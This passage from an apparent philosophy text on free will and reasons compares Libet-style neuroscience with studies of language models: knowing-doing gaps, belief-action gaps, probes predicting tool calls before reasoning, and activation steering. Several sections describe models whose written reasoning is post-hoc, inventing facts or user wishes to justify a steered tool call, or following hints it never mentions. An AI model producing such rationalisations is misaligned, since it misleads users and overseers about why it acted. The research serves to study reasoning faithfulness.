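So a model's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, much as Mary's walk depended on the light of Sirius. None of this variation requires irreducible chance, because the question and the model's parameters are only part of the system's state. For the same reason, setting the temperature to zero, as Porter did when testing models on moral dilemmas, does not by itself guarantee a repeatable answer.

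### Working out the best button and pressing another

Such randomness would scatter a model's choices around the one its reasoning supports. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found errors that mostly went in one direction. They tested Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized language models from Google, on a game with a set of coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an average that the player does not know. The player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible, so it must balance pressing the best button so far against learning about the others.

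A standard method for this game, called upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus to each button's average payment so far. In one simple version, the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of presses. A button that has paid 0.5 on average over four presses scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A button that paid 0.2 on its only press scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the method chooses it despite its lower average. A button that nobody has pressed has an infinite score, so the method tries every button at least once.

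Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the method, calculate the scores and then act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses. Its written calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent, it made the greedy choice, meaning the best of the buttons it had already tried. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64 per cent instead, and an appendix puts the correct calculations at 89 per cent.

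The greedy choice can be a mistake only while some buttons are untried, because after that the best button tried is the best overall. So in the typical error, the model calculated that it should press a new button but pressed a familiar one with a good record. When the researchers made it press every button once at the start, it played almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently compare buttons when it had a result for each one.

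When the record of the game showed one button again and again, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed that button 96 per cent of the time, even if it paid badly. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time. Training the small model on its own reasoning, with rewards for the payments it collected, made it try more buttons and copy less, but it still tried too few buttons and copied too often.

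### Measuring the gap between belief and action

The button-game researchers treated a model's written calculation as its knowledge. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure beliefs and values without relying on what the model wrote. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, in a simple 9 × 9 grid maze. The model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and moved up, down, left or right. They analysed 3,194 of these decisions from 200 runs, all at temperature 0.7.

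They estimated the model's beliefs with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes an input. Here the probes read where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and gave a probability for each possible state of the maze. The researchers inferred values by working backwards from the model's moves, looking for the values that would make those moves most likely. They then calculated what they call the belief-action gap:

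gap = (highest expected value of any action, given the belief) − (expected value of the action taken, given the belief)

Ruth's expected loss is 1.5 without the umbrella and 1 with it, so her gap is 0.5 if she leaves it and 0 if she takes it. If reasons determine actions in the way expected utility theory describes, and the researchers have measured the beliefs and values correctly, the gap should always be 0.

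| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from not knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

For the first column, the researchers forced the model to choose a move straight away. Reasoning reduced the gap by about 43 per cent, so the model's moves agreed better with its estimated beliefs and values. But those beliefs became vaguer. On states the probes had not been trained on, they located the agent within one square 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

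The vaguer beliefs may themselves account for some of the improvement. Suppose going up is worth 3 from one square and 0 from another, while going right is worth 1 from the first and 2 from the second. If the agent is certain it is in the first square and goes right, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. If it thinks both squares are equally likely, each move has an expected value of 1.5, so the same move leaves no gap. A probe that reads the agent's position less accurately can therefore shrink the measured gap even if the agent is no better at acting on what it believes.

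The total loss is less open to this problem, and it fell by only about 15 per cent. On states the probes had not seen in training, it barely fell, from 0.700 to 0.670. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, which makes the two columns harder to compare.

A more serious limit is that the inferred values predicted the model's behaviour poorly. On starting states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. With more than half of the predictions wrong, a gap between the inferred values and the model's moves may mean that the researchers misjudged its values, not that it failed to act on them.

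The 45.2 per cent accuracy has to be judged partly against the highest accuracy possible. At a temperature of 0.7, the model may make different moves from the same square. If it made its most frequent move only 60 per cent of the time, no forecast based on the square alone could be right more than 60 per cent of the time. The method can work well when the moves follow a consistent plan. In a separate maze with four rooms, it predicted 45.4 per cent of the model's own moves, but 96 per cent of a perfect planner's moves from the same activations. The activations therefore contained enough information to rank the squares by usefulness, even though the model's moves often did not follow that ranking.

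### When the preference settles

To see how a decision develops, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move immediately. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35. By the last quarter, this had risen to 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, which happened at a median of 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

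If beliefs caused these changes, a new preference should often follow a corrected belief. The researchers asked the model six factual questions at the same points, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and across those changes, any of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. In three cases the researchers examined closely, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and still walked into it. But they asked these questions separately from the decision, and a question may draw out information that the model did not use when it chose.

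The written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. When the researchers combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the maze 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence stating that the second most probable move was correct always changed which move was most probable if the original top move had a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time if it was at 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the top move 9.6 per cent of the time.

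By contrast, shifting the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random shift of the same size. Other ways of editing the activations might work better. Still, a choice that follows the text, whether or not the text is true, is a poor example of a choice that depends on the agent's beliefs about the maze.

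### Newer and stronger models

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and gpt-oss-20b is far smaller than the leading models, so these results may not hold for newer systems. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, compared seventeen fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that reasons first. They used 19,663 situations from text games, customer service and similar tasks. For each one, they asked a system what to do next and, separately, factual questions about the situation.

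GPT-6.1 chose correctly 88.4 per cent of the time. In 85 per cent of the cases where it chose wrongly, it had answered all the factual questions correctly. For the five most accurate fast systems, this share ranged from 73 to 81 per cent. The researchers conclude that when strong systems act wrongly, they have usually read the situation correctly.

That conclusion needs care, because GPT-6.1 answered all the questions correctly in 94 per cent of situations, so most of its errors were bound to occur in those situations. It chose wrongly in about 10 per cent of them, compared with about 30 per cent of the situations where it got at least one answer wrong, so misreading still made errors much more likely. The researchers also calculated the best moves exactly and found that many of the supposed errors were not errors. After correct answers, GPT-6.1's "wrong" choice was as good as the official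 one in 34 per cent of cases in one game, 64 per cent in another and 96 per cent in a third.

The factual questions may also have missed something the decision required. To rule this out, Li and colleagues constructed situations in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the action. Each came with four ordered rules and an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held. A fast commercial system called JEV chose correctly every time when given only a list of the facts. When it had to find the same facts in a record of past events, it chose correctly 79.1 per cent of the time, although it answered nearly all the separate questions about those facts correctly. Adding its own answers to the record raised this to 96.8 per cent, and a short program that applied the rules to its answers reached 99.6 per cent.

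GPT-6.1 scored 92.8 per cent from the record and 100 per cent from the list. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors in this test came from misreading. A model that reasons before it answers seems to have much less trouble combining facts than the fast systems do, although this result covers only one model and one kind of task.

### Weakness of will or failed computation

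A model that calculates the best action and takes another resembles Davidson's man who gets up to brush his teeth. But the resemblance is superficial unless the model really judged the first action best and still held that judgement when it acted. (Holton's sense requires a resolution, and none of these experiments gave the models an occasion to make one.)

JEV's errors with the rules do not fit this description. JEV answered the factual questions correctly one at a time, but nothing suggests that it had combined the answers into a judgement about what to do. When it received its own answers in one place, it nearly always chose correctly. By contrast, a list of the amounts and dates would not help Ruth, who can have 60 now or 100 in a month, because she already has them in mind. The gpt-oss-20b agent that walked into walls does not fit the description either, since nothing about a wall tempted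 it.

The button game comes closer. Gemma 2 wrote down which button scored highest immediately before pressing a different one, and it usually chose a button that had already given a high reward, much as a person might prefer a reward within reach. However, it calculated the scores because the researchers told it to, and a student can apply a formula on request without believing that the answer is the best thing to do. Aristotle compared the weak-willed person to a drunk man reciting the verses of Empedocles. A model that calculates correctly but doesn't use the result may be more like the reciter than like someone who has decided what is best.

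Experimenters could distinguish temptation from failed computation by changing one thing at a time. If the familiar button tempts the model, raising its past rewards should make the model press it more, even when the written calculation still favours a new button. If the model has trouble using the calculation, its errors should depend more on how long and complicated the record is. JEV's results in a household game fit the second pattern. When it still had to search for an object, its accuracy fell from 72 to 48 per cent once the record was longer than seven steps.

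If a model fails to take an action because it never judged that action best, the fault is in its reasoning, and its choice may still follow from the beliefs it did form. A model that judged the action best, and still held that judgement when it acted against it, would be harder for a defender of determination by reasons to explain. The defender would have to say, as he does about Ruth and the 60, that some stronger desire moved the model.

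## Whether the choice is made before the reasoning

When Karl asks Ruth why she took her umbrella, she says that she thought about the forecast. But suppose she had decided to take it before she thought about the forecast. Her reasoning would then have come too late to produce her choice, even if it was good and she reported it honestly. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have looked for choices like this by recording brain activity before people are aware of deciding. Computer scientists now look for such choices in language models by examining activations before a model writes its reasoning.

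Finding a choice that was made before the reasoning would not refute the thesis that reasons determine choices. Ruth already disliked getting wet and had already seen the grey sky, and these may have determined her choice before she put any reasoning into words. Her beliefs and desires would then still have determined the choice, even though the reasoning she offered for it did not. The finding would count against the thesis only if something other than a belief or a desire, such as random activity in her nerve cells, made the difference.

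### A clock and a moving hand

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to make a simple hand movement whenever they liked. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity while they watched a spot circle a screen like a clock hand. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move.

A single recording is too noisy to show much, so the researchers aligned many recordings by the moment of movement and averaged them. The average showed a slow build-up called the readiness potential. According to *Volition and the Brain*, it began an average of 635 milliseconds before the movement (range 1,200 to 225), while the urge to move came about 200 milliseconds before. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) puts the start of the build-up at about 550 milliseconds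 before the movement, still about 350 milliseconds before the urge.

Libet argued that the conscious urge had not started the process, because a cause can't come after its effect. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* quotes his claim that the brain "decides" to initiate certain actions, or at least prepares to, before the person is aware of any decision. But preparing to do something is very different from deciding to do it. For example, Karl puts his coat near the door in case it rains, but often leaves it there when he goes out.

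The participants had also consciously decided to move before any of this activity began. As *The performance of mind* points out, only the exact moment remained open. Nothing favoured one moment over another, so they were picking one, much as people pick one of several identical sweets.

The timing of the urge is also uncertain. *Decoding time from space*, a recent review of research using this kind of clock, connects the experiment with Libet's earlier finding that electrical stimulation of the brain's touch area had to last at least half a second before people felt anything. Libet concluded that people become aware of a touch late but experience it as having happened earlier. If experienced time can differ that much from the time of the underlying brain activity, a 350-millisecond gap between a brain signal and a reported urge is hard to interpret.

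*Free will beyond confusion*, a recent article on free will and criminal law, stresses that Libet thought the readiness potential marked only the initiation of a movement, which the person might not carry out. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this with a computer that turned on a stop light when it detected a readiness potential. People could still cancel the movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. So new information can still prevent the movement after the readiness potential starts.

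### Ten seconds before the button

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer gap in 2008. People in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, and reported which letter had been on a screen when they decided. The researchers trained a program to predict the button from patterns of brain activity. According to *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, activity in the frontopolar and parietal cortex predicted the choice 10 seconds before people were aware of it. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* gives a range of 7 to 10 seconds. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags a few seconds behind nerve cell activity, so the estimate depends on how researchers correct for the lag.

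Unlike Libet's signal, this one carried information about which action the person would take. But the program was right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

An accuracy of 60 per cent could arise in very different ways. Perhaps people decide ten seconds early on one press in five, the program detects every one of those decisions, and it guesses the rest:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

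We can't tell from the accuracy alone whether people decide early. Perhaps they do every time, but the scanner is too imprecise to show it clearly. Or perhaps nobody does, and the activity reflects a slight leaning towards one button that the person ends up following 60 per cent of the time.

A leaning like this could arise simply because people who are trying to act spontaneously often avoid repeating themselves. If Karl switches buttons on 60 per cent of presses, anyone who saw his last press can predict his next one with 60 per cent accuracy, even before he starts thinking about it.

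### Noise that drifts over a threshold

Suppose Karl leaves a party as soon as the noise rises above 90 decibels. If we recorded the noise at 50 parties, lined up the recordings at the moment he left, and averaged them, we would see the noise climbing steadily towards 90 before he left. This would not show that he had decided to leave when the climb began. On many other occasions the noise rose to 88 and died down again, but those occasions are not in the average because he did not leave.

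Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that the readiness potential arises in much the same way. In their model, a level of brain activity, x, changes a little at each moment:

change in x = (I − k × x) × length of the moment + noise

I is a steady push from having agreed to move at some point, and k controls how quickly the activity, x, leaks away. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. The push and the leak balance when x is 0.2, so the push alone would never produce a movement. Noise makes x fluctuate around 0.2, and the person moves when it happens to rise above 0.3.

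Every recording that ends in a movement ends at 0.3, but the usual level is about 0.2, so the average of these recordings has to rise. It rises gradually because the level at any moment is close to its level a moment earlier. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later examined what happens when the noise itself varies slowly, as it does in real brains.

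On this account, the decision to move immediately is made when the activity crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts the crossing at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to the time when people report becoming aware of deciding. Most of Libet's gap then disappears, because the start of the build-up was not a decision.

If activity is always drifting, as the model assumes, people should respond fastest to an unexpected cue when activity is already near the threshold. Schurger and colleagues tested this prediction by playing clicks at unpredictable times to people who were waiting to move, and asking them to respond to each click as fast as possible. The fastest responses did follow a build-up that had started well before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for the click itself.

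In *Probing for intentions*, researchers interrupted people and asked whether they were preparing to move. The build-up just before the question was no larger when people answered yes than when they answered no. This is hard to explain if the build-up is preparation that follows an unconscious decision.

If Schurger is right, Libet's participants had no hidden decision that their conscious selves learned about later. But noise helped to settle when they moved, and noise is not a reason. Their beliefs and desires determined that they would move at some point, not that they would do so at that particular moment. (The noise could be completely deterministic, like the noise that starts Buridan's donkey towards one bale.)

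### Choosing where a thousand dollars should go

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same signal precedes decisions that matter by comparing them with arbitrary ones. They showed 18 people pairs of non-profit organisations. In some blocks, participants chose which organisation should receive a $1,000 donation. In the others, they pressed either key and each organisation received $500 regardless. In every block, they kept their hands on the keys and responded as soon as they had decided, so the main difference was whether the choice had consequences.

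| | Consequential choices | Arbitrary choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Agreement with the person's earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| People with a significant build-up in the last second | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The arbitrary choices produced a clear readiness potential. The consequential ones did not produce one that differed significantly from zero, but that alone does not show there was no signal. Maoz and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with a signal and without one. They first measured the signal against brain activity before each pair appeared, and the Bayes factors were 0.47 for hard choices and 0.97 for easy ones, too close to 1 to be strong evidence either way. When they measured it against activity shortly before the key press, the factor was 0.33, meaning the data were about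 three times as probable without a signal as with one.

They explained the difference by extending Schurger's model so that the values of the options drive a consequential choice through one process in the brain, and noise drives an arbitrary choice through another. This would fit the view that reasons determine choices, because noise would drive the choice only when the person's reasons did not favour either option.

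However, the experiment does not show that people make consequential decisions consciously. It had no clock, so we can't tell when participants became aware of their choices. An unconscious process could also have produced the choices without producing this signal.

The participants had rated the organisations before the main experiment, and when two ratings were far apart, they gave the money to the higher-rated one 99 per cent of the time. A researcher could therefore have predicted these choices almost perfectly before the pair appeared on the screen. By Soon's standard this would be a very impressive early prediction, but the researcher would be relying on what the participants valued, before any of them had chosen between the two organisations.

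Some recent writers object to the whole experimental approach. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) argues that simple laboratory tasks suppress the flexibility that freedom requires, and so make people look like simple mechanisms. On his view, people govern themselves largely by judging past actions and using those judgements to shape later ones, a process that an experimenter cannot observe in the half second before a finger moves. This is a good reason not to generalise from Libet, but it hardly justifies giving up on experiments, since Maoz and colleagues studied choices with consequences using much the same equipment.

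### Reading a tool call before the reasoning starts

A language model's reasoning begins at a definite word, so researchers can inspect its activations immediately before that word without having to ask when it became aware of anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with two fairly small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, programs it could use to look something up or carry out an action. It reasoned in writing, then either called a tool or replied without one.

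The researchers trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model would call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a request that led to a tool call above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three.

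The scores dropped early in the reasoning and returned to almost 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed over 80 per cent of the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that these models can encode a decision before they begin reasoning in text, and that some of the reasoning may be for show.

How early a probe can predict an answer seems to depend on how much reasoning the question needs. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports probe scores for five models on four tasks, again before any written reasoning. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the tasks, which included spotting anachronisms, but only from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved the models' answers most on deduction. People show a similar difference. Someone who hears that Julius Caesar owned a telephone knows that something is wrong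 before explaining what, but most people have to work out 37 times 48.

### Altering the activations

A probe might detect something that accompanies a decision without affecting it. To test this, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations from cases where a model went on to call a tool, averaged those from cases where it did not, and subtracted one from the other:

v = average with a tool call − average without

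They then added a multiple of v to the model's activations to encourage a tool call, or subtracted it to discourage one, and counted how often the model's action changed. They used 100 new requests for each direction. The strongest alteration produced these results:

| Share of actions that changed | Qwen3-4B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| First test set (When2Call), encouraging a call | 62% | 21% |
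| First test set (When2Call), discouraging a call | 49% | 11% |
| Second test set (BFCL), encouraging a call | 53% | 79% |
| Second test set (BFCL), discouraging a call | 26% | 58% |

As a control, the researchers used a direction of similar size from an unrelated task about whether statements were true or false. This direction changed none of the actions, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the network.

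The reasoning often changed to fit the new action. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model replied that it could not play the song. After the alteration, it produced reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the normal and altered reasoning. On the first test set, their classifications matched for 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, both judged that it had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

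This is strong evidence that the direction affects what the models do, and that a model can write a justification for an action that somebody else has pushed it towards. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided before it reasoned. The researchers calculated v from activations before the reasoning, but they applied the alteration both while the model was reading the request and throughout its reasoning. The alteration may therefore have changed a decision that the model normally makes during its reasoning.

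Some of the results also suggest that the reasoning mattered. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without written reasoning, and with the strongest alteration its actions changed more often when it reasoned. When the researchers encouraged tool calls on the first test set, its actions changed 62 per cent of the time with reasoning and 29 per cent without. We would not expect reasoning to double the effect if the decision had been made beforehand and the reasoning had no influence on it. Perhaps the alteration works partly by steering the reasoning, which then leads to the action. The alteration also acts on more words when the model writes more.

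### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

We can sometimes show that a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer, even if we don't know when the model decided. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favoured answer A. If a model answered B without the hint and A with it, the hint had changed its answer. The study focused on cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

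Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes on their activations could predict whether they would switch to the hinted answer. The probes did this about as well as GPT-5-nano, another language model, did after reading the complete reasoning.

But a probe could detect that a model is easily influenced without detecting a finished decision. Ruth may know that Karl defers to experts and predict, before he has considered the arguments, that he will defer again. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so a model that follows one may be responding to a reason it fails to report. Its reasons could then still determine its answer, even though its stated reasons do not.

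### What the words alone give away

If a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model has a weather tool, anyone who reads the request can predict that the model will use the tool. The model's activations carry information about the request, so a probe could make the same prediction even if the model had not begun to decide. A high probe score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how well the text alone would predict the action.

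Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, made this comparison for a different choice. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to say something helpful or stay silent. They trained one classifier on the model's activations and another on only the words of the conversation.

| | Probe on activations | Classifier on the words |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reasons, before its reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
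| Model that reasons, after its reasoning | 0.976 | – |
| Model trained to answer at once | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning, the activations predicted the decision only slightly better than the words did, and the difference was within the margin of error. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose steeply only at the end. The last row shows that the method can find an early decision. After Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, the probe predicted the decision almost perfectly before the model produced any output.

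These scores come from short, reconstructed conversations. In complete ones, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond what the words predicted, so they do not claim that early signals are always absent. Their classifier relied on which words occurred and could not follow an argument. A probe might therefore outperform it by detecting the model's understanding of the conversation rather than a decision about what to do.

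These results do not contradict those for tool calls, since the models and tasks were different. It is often obvious whether a request matches an available tool, but not when to interrupt a conversation. The comparison still shows how much of an apparently early decision may come from the question.

### The next word and the final answer

The steep rise at the end of the reasoning is hard to interpret because by then the model may have written its conclusion, or be about to, and a probe could simply be picking up the words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a version of this problem that can arise anywhere in the reasoning. When a model weighs several options, it names them one after another. Just before it writes each name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name, whether or not it will choose that option.

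To separate the two, they looked at moments when a model was about to name a wrong option and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to identify the next option the model would name and another to identify its final answer. On an artificial reasoning task with Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the second 22.1 per cent. Chance was about 23 per cent for the first and 19 per cent for the second. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 86.7 and 24.0 per cent.

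The probe for the final answer did succeed shortly before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 18 per cent sixteen tokens before, no better than chance, then 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before. It fell again once the model had written the answer. One token before the answer, the probe was mostly detecting the next word, which a researcher who tested only that position might have mistaken for a decision.

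To check whether the second probe was too weak to find the answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal even at a tenth of full strength, although it might still have missed an answer that the model encoded in some other way. In a second test, which they describe as exploratory, they replaced the activations just before one option's name with activations from just before another's. This changed the option the model named next in 70 per cent of cases but almost never changed its final answer.

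They found the opposite pattern with a different model and task. Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and academic subjects, and the researchers used probes that could draw on everything up to the current word. In one layer, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat it by 23.

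The final-answer probe in this setting beat the guessing strategy by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option, so it was not just copying the text. It also did more than detect the correct answer, because on questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent.

Activations can carry information about a model's final answer long before the model outputs it. Han and colleagues could not determine why the two settings gave different results, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. They add that even the strong result does not show when the model committed to an answer.

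### When a prediction shows that a choice has been made

If determinism is true, it was settled a century ago that Ruth would take her umbrella this morning, but it would be odd to say that she made the choice then. Even an early, accurate prediction may rely on the causes of a choice that the agent has not yet made. This applies to the scan ten seconds before a button press, the ratings that predicted donations and the probe with a score of 0.95.

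A better test is whether the choice still depends on what the agent thinks next. Karl may know at breakfast that Ruth will almost certainly take her umbrella. If she would leave it at home after working out that the rain will have passed by nine, her later thinking can still make a difference. (She may already have decided and be willing to change her mind, so the test does not show exactly when she first decided. But it does show whether her reasoning matters.)

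Schultze-Kraft's stop light is a test of this kind for people. To test a model's tool calls, experimenters could alter its activations to push it towards one action, stop when it writes its first word of reasoning, and then supply reasoning that argues for the opposite action. If the model still performed the first action, that would be good evidence that it had chosen the action before reasoning.

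Mendi and Bent ran a similar test by interfering with the model's reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. These changes alone don't show that the content of the reasoning mattered, because any disruption pushed the model towards speaking almost every time, as it does when it doesn't reason. But keeping the first half of the model's own reasoning, instead of filler, brought its decisions modestly but reliably closer to the original ones, so the content did affect the decision. The belief-action gap study also suggests this. Its model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, and when the researchers swapped in other reasoning, the move usually followed it.

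Reasoning can also overturn an early leaning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to find out which way Qwen3-8B was leaning before it answered. In five of the six "drive" runs that Jo could examine, the early leaning was read as "walk".

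Six runs is a very small sample, and the readings depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. But the second model usually output "drive" when given activations from unrelated texts, so its own bias does not explain why it output "walk" here. If the readings were right, treating them as finished decisions would have meant being wrong about five of those six answers.
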